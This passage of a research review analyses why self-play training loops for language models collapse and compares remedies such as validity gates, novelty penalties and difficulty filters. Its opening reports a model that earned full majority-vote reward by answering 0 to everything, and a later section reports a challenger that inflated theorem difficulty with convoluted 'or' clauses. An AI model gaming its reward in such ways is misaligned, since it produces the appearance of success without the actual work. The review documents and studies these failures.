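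*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of training on science problems with a majority-vote reward, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to a question about a sugar solution and to another about a spinning wheel. Its reasoning had reached the correct answers, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but because all its attempts ended in 0, it earned the full reward and a recorded pass rate of 100 percent. Judging by the training log, the tasks would seem to have become easy, which is the opposite of how adversarial collapse looks.

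In ungated runs where the solver learned from agreement among its own attempts, accuracy collapsed faster when the challenger judged difficulty by the true output. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They attribute it to the challenger's focus on clean, well-defined tasks, where the solver's attempts can most quickly converge on a shared answer, whether or not it is correct.

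Scoring the challenger against the true output draws it towards tasks on which the solver is confidently wrong, and the agreement reward then makes the solver more confident in its wrong answers. Suppose the challenger's reward is one minus the solver's pass rate, and seven of the solver's eight attempts give the same wrong answer while one is right. The pass rate is one in eight when judged by the true output, which gives the challenger a reward of 0.875, but seven in eight when judged by agreement, which gives it only 0.125.

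### How much a gate can leak

Pu and colleagues next changed the Python gate so that it still admitted every valid program but also admitted each invalid one with a fixed probability, called the leak rate. The rewards for both roles depended on agreement.

| Leak rate | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out Python programs | 67.4% | 66.8% | 65.1% | 0.4% |

The leak rate had two thresholds. At 5 percent, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks jumped from 16 to 44 points, while held-out accuracy barely moved. Held-out accuracy collapsed at a leak rate somewhere between 20 and 40 percent. Pu and colleagues suspect that older tasks in the pool protected the solver at leak rates between the two thresholds, but they have no formal explanation.

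The choice of test also affects where the second threshold appears. On a mixed test, which includes easier and different kinds of problem, the model started at about 31 percent. After training, it scored 61.9 percent with no leaks and 32.9 percent at a leak rate of 40 percent. At the 40 percent rate, the model seemed not to have improved, although it had lost nearly all its skill at the task it was training on. The mixed score fell below its starting level only at a leak rate of 70 percent.

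A leak rate is not the share of bad tasks in the pool. If a fraction v of the challenger's programs are valid and the leak rate is ε, the invalid share of the programs that pass the gate is

(1 − v)ε / (v + (1 − v)ε)

At a leak rate of 40 percent, invalid programs make up 4 percent of those admitted when nine in ten of the challenger's programs are valid, 29 percent when half are, and 78 percent when only one in ten is. If training on invalid tasks makes the challenger write fewer valid programs, a growing share of the programs that pass the same gate will be invalid. Pu and colleagues describe a feedback loop of this kind and argue that it makes self-play less tolerant of errors than training on fixed problems.

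For comparison, they cite a theorem about fixed problems, in which learning reverses only when a faulty verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Applied to leaks, the theorem would imply that every leak rate below 100 percent is safe. The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns mistakes in marking answers, while the leaks are mistakes in choosing tasks.

Introducing leaks later did not help. One run had a strict gate for 150 steps and then a leak rate of 5 percent. It kept up with the fully gated run through step 400, but its accuracy was only 42.0 percent at step 450 and 48.1 percent at step 500, while the fully gated run scored 67.4 and 68.6 percent. It also did much worse than the run that leaked at 5 percent from the beginning. Late leaks may do more harm, or the difference may reflect variation between runs, but in either case a 5 percent leak rate is not reliably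 safe.

### Agreement on valid problems

Rewarding agreement can cause collapse even when every task is valid, although the gated runs suggest otherwise. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on problems from DAPO-17k, an existing mathematics collection. In 600-step runs, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. In a longer run on the full collection, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found.

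The gated runs in *Survive or Collapse* ended by step 700 and might have failed if they had continued. But run length alone can't explain the difference, because He and colleagues' runs with 512 problems failed within 600 steps. The larger model may have helped, or its most common answers may have been right more often on Python programs than the smaller model's were on mathematics. He and colleagues find that training on agreement mostly strengthens the answers a model already prefers, so it helps when those answers tend to be right.

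This doesn't explain why more problems make matters worse, or why a model might give one answer to all of them. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on shared parameters. In the simplest version, every problem has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them with probability p. With three attempts per update, the average push on that answer's log-odds is proportional to

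p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when below, so each problem moves towards the answer the model already favours. But some parameters affect every problem at once, such as a general preference for the answer 0. A small shared preference grows while p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, because when the model is undecided about a problem, pushing it towards one answer strengthens the next push in that direction. Once the model is confident about a problem, the effect reverses.

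The outcome depends on a race. With N problems, each receives only 1/N of the training, so the model takes longer to become confident about any of them. The shared preference collects a signal from every problem and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. More problems therefore give it more time to take over. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the initial size of the shared preference, λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. In experiments with a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back.

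If the theory carries over to self-play, a challenger that aims for 50 percent agreement could make this failure more likely. R-Zero's difficulty band selects questions on which the solver's answers only partly agree, so it keeps supplying the undecided problems on which a shared preference can grow. This is a conjecture because the theory assumes a fixed set of problems. The unstable range also narrows with more attempts per problem.

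### Invalid questions in R-Zero

R-Zero doesn't check whether a question has an answer. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol judge 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first five iterations on Qwen3-4B-Base. The share judged valid fell from 76.5 to 39.5 percent. Among the fifth-iteration questions that passed an agreement filter, only 27.6 percent were judged valid. The filter made the training set worse, probably because invalid questions often split the solver's votes.

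Li, Huang and colleagues then measured the harm by training the base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in the first version, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the second, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17 to 46.54 after training on the version with invalid questions, and from 46.17 to 49.91 after training on the repaired version.

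Neither version involved a challenger that could make the questions harder, so this is good evidence that invalid questions can limit a solver's improvement by themselves. However, the repairs may also have made the questions better in other ways. With two fifths of its questions invalid, the model gained almost nothing but did not get worse. R-Zero itself had fallen to 34.60 by the tenth iteration, which suggests that the self-play loop adds to the harm.

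Li, Huang and colleagues also built a system that discourages invalid and repetitive questions, and it was still improving at iteration 10. When they removed the validity feedback, the system collapsed late in training. Removing the novelty feedback caused only a mild decline, and the system still outperformed the base model.

One of their measurements is consistent with difficulty being a further cause. By the tenth iteration, about half of R-Zero's questions were valid, but the solver's majority answer was right on only 2.06 percent of those with a verified answer. The same solver still averaged 34.60 on the benchmarks, so a general loss of ability can't easily explain the 2.06 percent. The valid questions may have become far too hard for the solver, or it may have learned wrong answers to the kinds of question R-Zero kept producing. Testing an earlier solver on the same questions would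 help distinguish these explanations.

### What running a program cannot check

A gate that runs programs can check what they output, but not whether they do what the task describes. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) tested both what such a gate can check and what it can't, using Qwen3-4B-Base. Their solver learned over three rounds by imitating its own successful attempts, without GRPO. Every program had to run and print one line, so they could vary the source of the answers while keeping this check in place.

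The first test used a mistake the base model already makes. It usually rounds 54.5 to 55, whereas Python rounds it to the even number, 54. On test questions where the two rules differ, the base model followed the wrong rule in about 61 percent of attempts. This fell to 4 percent in both runs when the answers came from running the programs. When the answers were the challenger's own unchecked predictions, it was 67 percent in one run and 42 percent in the other. Unreliable answers to valid programs therefore corrected the mistake weakly and erratically but did not cause a collapse, though three rounds may be too few to produce one.

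Chauhan and colleagues then trained the model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The challenger wrote a description of each task and a program to carry it out, and the solver saw only the description and the input. The programs ran without errors but contained the misreading. In the first round of one run, they gave the misread answer on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds of training on such answers, the solver followed the correct reading in at most 3 percent of attempts. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs instead, the solver did so in 23 to 58 percent of attempts.

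An execution gate would accept all of these faulty tasks. The problem doesn't arise in *Survive or Collapse* because its solver sees the program itself, so no description can contradict it. The gate may therefore work better for output-prediction tasks than for mathematics problems or software tasks written in ordinary language.

### Hard tasks that pass the gate

Most importantly for adversarial collapse, the gated runs kept learning even though the challenger's reward favoured harder tasks, so a difficulty reward was not enough to cause collapse, at least in this setting. In Yang's experiments with program proofs, by contrast, a run collapsed under a reward that favoured hopeless tasks, although the system checked every specification's format and syntax.

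A validity gate does not limit how hard a task can be. A Python program can carry out millions of arithmetic operations in ten seconds and give the same result every time, but no solver could work through them in the 2,048 tokens allowed for an answer. The puzzles that Allen and Stäblein used for training all had solutions, but their solver still solved far fewer than intended.

Some of the stability in *Survive or Collapse* may come from a second filter, which restricts the pool to tasks whose difficulty suits the solver. Late in the fully gated run, fewer than 1 percent of the challenger's outputs entered the pool, and Pu and colleagues identify this difficulty filter, not the gate, as the main limit. In the gated run that used true outputs for both rewards, the solver learned quickly from new tasks until about step 160, improved more slowly by practising older ones until about step 440,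 and then stopped improving.

Pu and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the challenger's limited capacity to produce suitable tasks. The solver still had more to learn, since it got about three in ten held-out programs wrong. If most of the rejected tasks were too hard for the solver, the filter prevented a collapse by keeping them out of training. Most could instead have been too easy, and the solver's pass rates on them would distinguish the two cases.

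## What the attempted remedies reveal about the cause

Each remedy for failing self-play assumes a cause. If the tasks become too hard for the solver, keeping them at a level it can manage should be enough to keep it learning. If the tasks are repetitive, defective or unlike real problems, controlling their difficulty should not prevent the failure, but changing their content should.

### The difficulty band in R-Zero

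R-Zero guards against questions that are too hard by giving the challenger a target of 50 percent agreement and by filtering the training set with a difficulty band. When Huang and colleagues removed the band, Qwen3-4B-Base's scores fell by only 0.7 points in mathematics but by about 6 in general reasoning.

Without the filter, the solver's scores fell more in general reasoning than in mathematics. This is hard to explain by difficulty alone, because all the questions are mathematical, and an excess of impossibly hard ones should have hurt mathematics more. The filter also serves as a crude check on quality, which may account for some of the loss in general reasoning. The scores come from the first iteration, so they can't show whether the filter matters more later.

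R-Zero's benchmark scores eventually fell even with both defences in place. This is evidence against excessive difficulty as the cause, but only to the extent that the defences worked. Both depend on how much the answers agree, regardless of whether they are correct, and Li, Huang and colleagues found that a smaller share of the questions were valid after filtering than before.

### A curriculum written in advance

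Fan and colleagues blame the instability of R-Zero on a challenger that chases a changing solver, as in their mathematical model. Their remedy, DARC, takes the changing solver out of the challenger's training. The challenger receives a document and a target pass rate of 80, 50 or 20 percent, and writes a question based on the document. A fixed copy of the base model then attempts the question several times. If its pass rate is D and the target is τ, the challenger earns

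1 − |D − τ|

A question with no basis in the document scores −1. After training on 20,000 documents, the challenger writes all the questions, and the solver works through them from easy to hard. The labels now come from a copy of the solver that is given the document. It answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The solver in training is given only the question.

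The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks. SPICE is another self-play system whose challenger writes questions from documents, but it keeps adapting to the current solver.

| Base model | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.6 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

Fan and colleagues ran SPICE with the same documents and prompts as DARC, so comparing them gives the best available estimate of the gain from separating the two roles, 2.0 to 2.4 points. That estimate is still uncertain because SPICE takes its labels directly from the documents and because the result depends on how well the rerun worked. Yu and colleagues list SPICE's originally reported scores, and against those DARC's lead on the two Qwen models would be less than one point.

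Other comparisons suggest that difficulty control contributed only a small part of DARC's gain. On Qwen3-4B, DARC raised the mathematics average from 53.1 to 66.7. Training on the easy questions alone raised it to 65.3, and ordinary next-word training on the same documents, with no questions, raised it to 62.9. On Qwen3-8B, next-word training on the documents accounted for a smaller share of the gain, 2.2 of 7.8 points.

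Fan and colleagues also trained the 8B model on questions calibrated to the 4B model. It scored 70.9 in mathematics, compared with 71.1 when the questions were calibrated to its own ability. If success depended on matching tasks closely to the solver's ability, this mismatch should have lowered the score by more than 0.2 points.

The improved labels may not explain much either. When Qwen3-4B gave different answers with and without the document, those given with it won only 50.9 percent of the comparisons, and 39.2 percent when the document was long. Replacing these labels with ordinary majority votes lowered the mathematics average by 1.7 points.

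During training, the solver's reward dipped at steps 32 and 64, when the questions moved up a difficulty level, while its score on a separate mathematics test kept rising. A healthy rise in difficulty should produce this pattern. But DARC's challenger writes all its questions before the solver starts training, so no arms race can develop between them. The results show that a model can improve without an arms race, but they don't show that the arms race is what harmed R-Zero.

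### Predicting which tasks are useful

In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues target difficulty more directly. They count a task as useful if the solver passes one, two or three of eight attempts. Measuring this is slow for software tasks, where a single attempt can take tens of minutes, so their system, PROPEL, trains a small classifier to predict whether a task will be useful. The classifier's input is the internal activations of a fixed language model processing the task. The challenger then gets a higher reward for valid tasks that the classifier scores highly.

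The classifiers for mathematics and short programs were right only 61 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but training a challenger against them still raised the share of useful tasks considerably. The challenger was Qwen3.5-4B for mathematics and short programs, and Qwen3.5-27B for software bugs.

| Tasks | Fixed solver | Useful before training | Useful after training |
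|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Short programs | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics, checked answers only | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics, checked answers only | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Bugs in unfamiliar software projects | Qwen3.5-27B | 9.8% | 19.6% |

Some of this improvement came from more programs being valid rather than from their difficulty. For the 3B solver, the share of valid programs rose from 67 to 91 percent. The useful share of those valid programs rose from 15 to 22 percent, well short of doubling. For the 7B solver, the useful share of valid programs rose from 8 to 14 percent.

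Wolf and colleagues also trained a challenger on the 3B solver's actual results, but only 14.0 percent of its programs were useful. This approach took 53,664 solver attempts, compared with 22,592 to prepare the classifier. Thirty training steps is a short run, but the result fits Wei and colleagues' finding in SSR that pass rates are a noisy guide for a challenger. A challenger that controls difficulty this poorly may fail to lower it when it should, but it will also struggle to keep raising it over many iterations.

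Aiming at difficulty also made the challenger more repetitive. For the 3B solver, the share of programs on the most common topic, sorting and order, rose from 32 to 74 percent. Wolf and colleagues then trained two classifiers and used the lower of their scores, so that the challenger would have to satisfy both. The share on the most common topic fell only to 69 percent, and the useful share fell to 17.3 percent. In one mathematics run with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the challenger's output collapsed completely. The solver stayed fixed in all these experiments, which shows that a challenger can become repetitive without competing against an improving solver. It also means that Wolf and colleagues didn't test whether better-aimed tasks keep a solver learning.

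### A solver that loses its randomness

Bailey, Wen and colleagues encountered two failures in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that are easy to mistake for adversarial collapse. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a compiler checks each proof. For every theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, the challenger writes a related but simpler one, and the solver makes eight attempts at each. The challenger gets no reward for a theorem the solver never proves, or for one among the easiest 30 percent. Otherwise, its reward is higher when the solver's pass rate is lower.

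In the first failure, described earlier, the solver came to solve each problem either always or never. This happened when Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem.

An example shows how a loss of randomness produces this pattern. Suppose the solver knows two methods and chooses its favourite 60 percent of the time. On half of the problems only the favourite works, and on the other half only the alternative works. Its pass rates are 60 and 40 percent, the average is 50 percent, and fewer than 2 percent of groups of eight attempts are unanimous. If training then makes the solver choose its favourite 99 percent of the time, the pass rates become 99 and 1 percent. The average is still 50 percent, but 92 percent of groups are unanimous, and in half of those every attempt fails.

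In this example, the share of all-fail groups has risen from less than 1 percent to 46 percent on valid problems that haven't changed. The share of all-pass groups has risen just as much, whereas runaway difficulty should make all-pass groups disappear.

Bailey and colleagues solved this with a new training rule for the solver, which reinforces only correct proofs, and only on problems the solver passes at most half the time. Under the old rule, CISPO, self-play had ended with essentially the same solve rate as training on the target theorems alone. Under the new rule, the solver's randomness stayed stable, its pass rates spread out, and the challenger began to learn. The challenger's reward was the same under both rules, which is good evidence that the problem lay in the solver's training.

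### A guide for the challenger

The second failure appeared in long runs, when the challenger learned to make theorems hard in artificial ways. To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the guide, which is another copy of the base model. They fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples to teach it the right format, then kept it fixed. The guide scores each new theorem on its clarity and its relevance to the unproved target. The challenger's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the guide's score, so a theorem with an ideal pass rate still earns little if it is irrelevant or convoluted.

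Without the guide, the challenger came to write theorems whose conclusions were long strings of alternatives joined by "or". More than 80 percent of its theorems eventually had such conclusions, compared with less than 10 percent of the targets. The conclusions were also nearly ten times as long.

The solver could still prove these theorems some of the time, and the run without the guide produced more theorems suitable for training than the full system did. Adversarial collapse would have left the solver with fewer and fewer theorems it could ever prove. Here the difficulty stayed in a usable range, but the theorems became less useful for proving the targets.

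The guide's measured benefit was modest. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of targets it would eventually solve, and got 67.1 percent with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. These estimates varied by about 1.1 percent when they refitted the curve to part of the data. A frozen challenger did worse than one trained without a guide, because the solver soon mastered the frozen challenger's theorems.

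In another version, the challenger had no guide and didn't see the targets. It wrote many theorems that were suitably hard for the solver, but this wasn't enough to help the solver prove more targets than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The full system kept proving new targets for 200 rounds and eventually proved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could with four attempts at each. The main measure can't fall even if the solver gets worse, because it counts a theorem as solved if any attempt has ever succeeded. But the solver's success rate within each round, measured over eight attempts, also rose steadily.

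### Penalties for repetition

Li and colleagues designed R-Diverse because they believed R-Zero's questions vary in wording but repeat the same skills. R-Zero penalizes questions that share phrases with others in the same batch, so it misses a question that repeats one from an earlier iteration, or one that restates a puzzle about chickens and rabbits in terms of cars and wheels.

R-Diverse compares solution methods. A coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral names for the objects. A second model converts the program into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the methods are. The system stores the vectors of accepted questions from all earlier iterations. If a new question has a highest similarity of m to any stored question and an average similarity of a, the penalty is

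½ max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ max(0, a − 0.25)

A question with a close match of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25 points, half the maximum score for difficulty. Old questions also make up 30 percent of the solver's training set.

Qwen3-4B's mathematics average had already reached 50.68 after three iterations, and it rose to 52.59 after five. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.18 to 55.40 after three iterations and 56.46 after five. On the 4B model, removing both the memory of earlier questions and the replay of old ones lowered the final score to 49.62, while removing only the replay lowered it to 51.18. Going back to comparing the wording lowered it to 50.50.

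R-Diverse kept improving without a new difficulty target, but it may still have affected difficulty. Between the first and third iterations, the iteration-1 solver's accuracy on new questions fell by 12.0 points in R-Zero and 7.5 in R-Diverse. With 200 questions per set, that gap could easily be chance. If the gap is real, a penalty meant to prevent repetition also slowed the rise in difficulty, and either effect could have kept the solver improving. Replaying old questions also has two effects, since it prevents forgetting and gives the solver easier work.

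In *OCNR*, a detector learns to use the solver's internal representations to recognize problems the solver has already trained on, and the challenger loses reward for proposing anything too similar. This method can be added to an existing self-play system without changing the rest of it, so it is a cleaner test than R-Diverse of whether repetition causes collapse. *OCNR* reports that models kept improving over many more rounds on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

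Li, Huang and colleagues reran R-Zero and both novelty methods under the same conditions. They also tested R-Quest, their own system for discouraging invalid and repetitive questions. The table shows the best mathematics average each system reached within five rounds.

| System | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.17 | 24.90 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 28.25 |
| OCNR | 49.57 | 28.12 |
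| R-Diverse | 49.82 | 28.61 |
| R-Quest | 51.64 | 30.69 |

R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero on Qwen3-4B was 3.5 points in the original paper but only 0.7 here. Both comparisons use R-Zero's best score, so they don't show how much the novelty methods help once R-Zero has begun to decline, which is when they should help most.

R-Quest draws its feedback from two models. Before self-play begins, its solver learns to answer "INVALID" when a question has a flaw. During self-play, the solver votes on each question nine times, and the challenger loses reward if more than half of the votes reject it. For novelty, a fixed copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the same batch. A single match removes the reward. If a fraction p of the batch is of the same type, a question passes with probability of about

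(1 − p)⁸

This is 43 percent when a tenth of the batch is of the same type, but only 6 percent when three tenths are.

On Qwen3-4B, R-Quest beat R-Zero's best score in all ten rounds and reached 51.92 in the last. R-Quest collapsed only without its validity feedback, so invalid questions seem to have been the more serious problem. *Survive or Collapse* likewise emphasizes validity gates.

More novelty didn't always improve results. When Li, Huang and colleagues compared each question with 16 others, the five most common types made up 16.8 percent of the questions in the fourth round, down from 30.0 percent, but the benchmark average was lower throughout. They suggest that this strict comparison suppressed harder variants of familiar questions. If so, some apparent repetition is useful practice at increasing difficulty.

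### Human examples and realistic bugs

Yu and colleagues tried to keep the challenger close to human-written problems. In their system, R-Few, the challenger's prompt includes up to five examples from a small pool, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and generated problems of middling difficulty. The pool is 1 or 5 percent of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 web problems. On nine benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 49.9 with the smaller pool and 50.7 with the larger, compared with 48.2 for R-Zero. Qwen3-8B averaged 55.1 and 56.7, compared with 53.7. R-Few also plateaued later than R-Zero.

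The generated questions became harder in both R-Zero and R-Few. Yu and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3-8B on questions from different stages of training, using Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as the reference, and Qwen's error rate rose similarly for both systems. But R-Zero's questions grew extremely long, while R-Few's stayed about the same length. R-Few also kept improving for longer, so rising difficulty can't be the whole explanation for R-Zero's trouble.

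Selecting problems by difficulty still helped. Without it, R-Few's mathematics average on Qwen3-8B fell from 71.0 to 69.1, or 1.5 points above R-Zero. Leaving the challenger untrained lowered the average further, to 68.0. The human problems also come with answers, so they could have helped simply by giving the solver some reliable labels.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) separates difficulty from content more clearly. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, acts as both the challenger, which plants bugs in working programs, and the solver, which repairs them. Unit tests check the repairs. The challenger receives a reward of 1 for a bug with an intermediate repair rate, loses reward for one that the solver always or never repairs, and loses the most for an invalid bug.

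Choi and colleagues first ran this system without any remedy and tested saved versions of each role against fixed versions of the other. As training went on, a fixed solver repaired fewer of the challenger's bugs, and the solver in training repaired more of a fixed challenger's bugs. Both roles were improving, as the designers intended. But on realistic bugs, the solver improved early and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

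The solver kept improving on generated bugs, so it was still learning from its tasks, but it was learning to repair bugs that seldom occur in practice. Its performance on realistic bugs stopped improving and then declined, and a fixed solver would solve fewer of the tasks over time because they were getting harder. These are two of the signs of adversarial collapse, so someone who looked only at realistic bugs could miss that the solver was still learning.

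The remedy uses 900 reference bugs, taken in equal numbers from four sources: people, people editing a model's code, and the ordinary mistakes of two coding models. The challenger gets a bonus when its edit resembles the reference bugs more than its recent edits have, and the solver practises on some of the reference bugs. The average repair rate across the four sources was 7.0 percentage points, or 24 percent, higher than with ordinary self-play, which implies an increase from about 29 to 36 percent. The gain was 11 points on bugs from models and 3.4 on bugs involving people.

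The difficulty part of the reward stayed the same, so a better difficulty target can't explain the gain. But the test bugs came from the same four sources as the reference bugs, though from different programs. Some of the gain may therefore come from direct practice on the kinds of bug in the test rather than from a healthier challenger.

### Rewarding progress on real problems

The remedies above reward tasks for properties that should make them useful. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) reward usefulness directly in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. Their challenger writes problems, a solver trains on them, and the challenger is rewarded according to how much the solver then improves on a set of hard problems from mathematics benchmarks. The reward doesn't depend on how difficult the challenger's problems are.

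The hard problems are ones the base model failed in all 128 attempts. A true pass rate above about 2.3 percent would be unlikely to produce so many failures in a row. Even at that rate, 83 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so a solver trained directly on these problems would get very little signal, much like a solver after adversarial collapse.

Sundaram and colleagues found that practice on the challenger's problems let the solver start learning. This suggests that a shortage of successes can be reversed by supplying suitable intermediate problems. However, their solver had not been through a failed training run. A solver that had learned wrong answers or lost its randomness might be harder to rescue.

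Rewarding measured progress also worked better than rewarding an intermediate pass rate, and it avoided the instability and loss of variety common in earlier systems. A question's structure and whether it was well posed mattered more than whether its label was right. This is consistent with the harm that invalid questions caused in R-Zero, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that wrong labels are the main problem. The finding and that view may be compatible if wrong labels do little damage when they are limited in number but a lot when they are the majority.

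Rewarding the challenger for how much its problems improve the solver is the least informative remedy about the cause of collapse, because it should help whatever the cause is. Problems that are too hard, too easy, repetitive or impossible all fail to improve the solver, so the challenger earns little reward for any of them.

### Comparing the remedies

Remedies that changed content have the better record of extending improvement. In the papers that compared them with R-Zero on Qwen3-4B, R-Zero peaked after three iterations, while R-Diverse improved for five and R-Quest reached its highest score in the tenth. The theorem-proving system with a guide lasted for 200 rounds, though its rounds aren't comparable with R-Zero's iterations. It also rewards a moderate pass rate, so it addresses both content and difficulty.

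The remedies aimed mainly at difficulty haven't shown whether controlling difficulty alone can extend a self-play loop. DARC used a single prepared curriculum and PROPEL kept its solver fixed, so only R-Zero's band was tested with a solver that improved over several iterations. That band didn't prevent a decline, but it measured difficulty badly, so the result doesn't rule out difficulty control.

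Few of these experiments tested a remedy against a falling pass rate. R-Diverse's developers published a full cross-table but didn't measure R-Zero's pass rates after the decline began. The closest test is by Li, Huang and colleagues, who measured accuracy on valid questions in the tenth round. R-Zero's majority answer was right 2.06 percent of the time, compared with 54.69 percent for R-Quest. R-Quest's remedy for invalid and repetitive questions thus prevented a near-total loss of accuracy on current tasks, although both systems aimed for 50 percent agreement.

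That is strong evidence that the remedy works, but weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct. R-Quest's solver learned to spot invalid questions from examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. These included valid problems with checked answers, and a tenth of each round's training data came from the same collection. The checked answers might have stopped the solver from converging on wrong answers even if the challenger had kept writing invalid questions. Most of the other remedies also change more than their stated target.

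| Remedy | Intended to prevent | What else could explain its effect |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero's band | Tasks that are too easy or too hard | Removes some questions with wrong labels |
| DARC | A challenger chasing a changing solver | Adds 20,000 documents and a new source of labels |
| PROPEL | Tasks outside the target difficulty | Produces more valid programs |
| Guide for theorem proving | Convoluted or irrelevant theorems | Ties the challenger to human-written targets |
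| R-Diverse | Repeated skills | Replays old questions and may slow the rise in difficulty |
| OCNR | Repeated problems | May also change difficulty |
| R-Quest | Invalid and repeated questions | Adds problems with checked answers |
| R-Few | Drift from human problems | Adds human answers and selects by difficulty |
| Anchored Self-Play | Unrealistic bugs | Gives direct practice on the kinds of bug in the test |
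| Reward for progress | Tasks that don't help | Discourages every kind of bad task |

DARC, the theorem prover, R-Quest, R-Few, Anchored Self-Play and the reward for progress all bring in material from outside the loop, such as documents, human problems or checked answers. None of the diagnoses mentions this material, yet it could help a loop that is failing for almost any reason. If it accounts for much of the improvement, the success of these remedies is weak evidence about whether hard, invalid or repetitive tasks caused the original failure. OCNR and R-Diverse are exceptions, because they compare the challenger's questions only with its own earlier ones, though R-Diverse needs two outside models to do it.

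Even a remedy that changed only one thing might work by interrupting a later step in a chain of causes. Suppose harder questions led to wrong labels, and the wrong labels made the solver worse. Correcting the labels would stop the decline, even though rising difficulty had started it. Making the questions easier would also stop the decline, even though harder questions with correct labels would have caused only a plateau.

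To isolate the effect of difficulty, researchers could run two R-Zero loops on equally varied sets of valid, correctly labeled questions. Only one loop would discard questions that its solver almost never gets right. If both loops kept improving, the earlier decline must have depended on bad questions or bad labels. If only the loop that kept the hardest questions stalled, its questions had become too hard for its solver.
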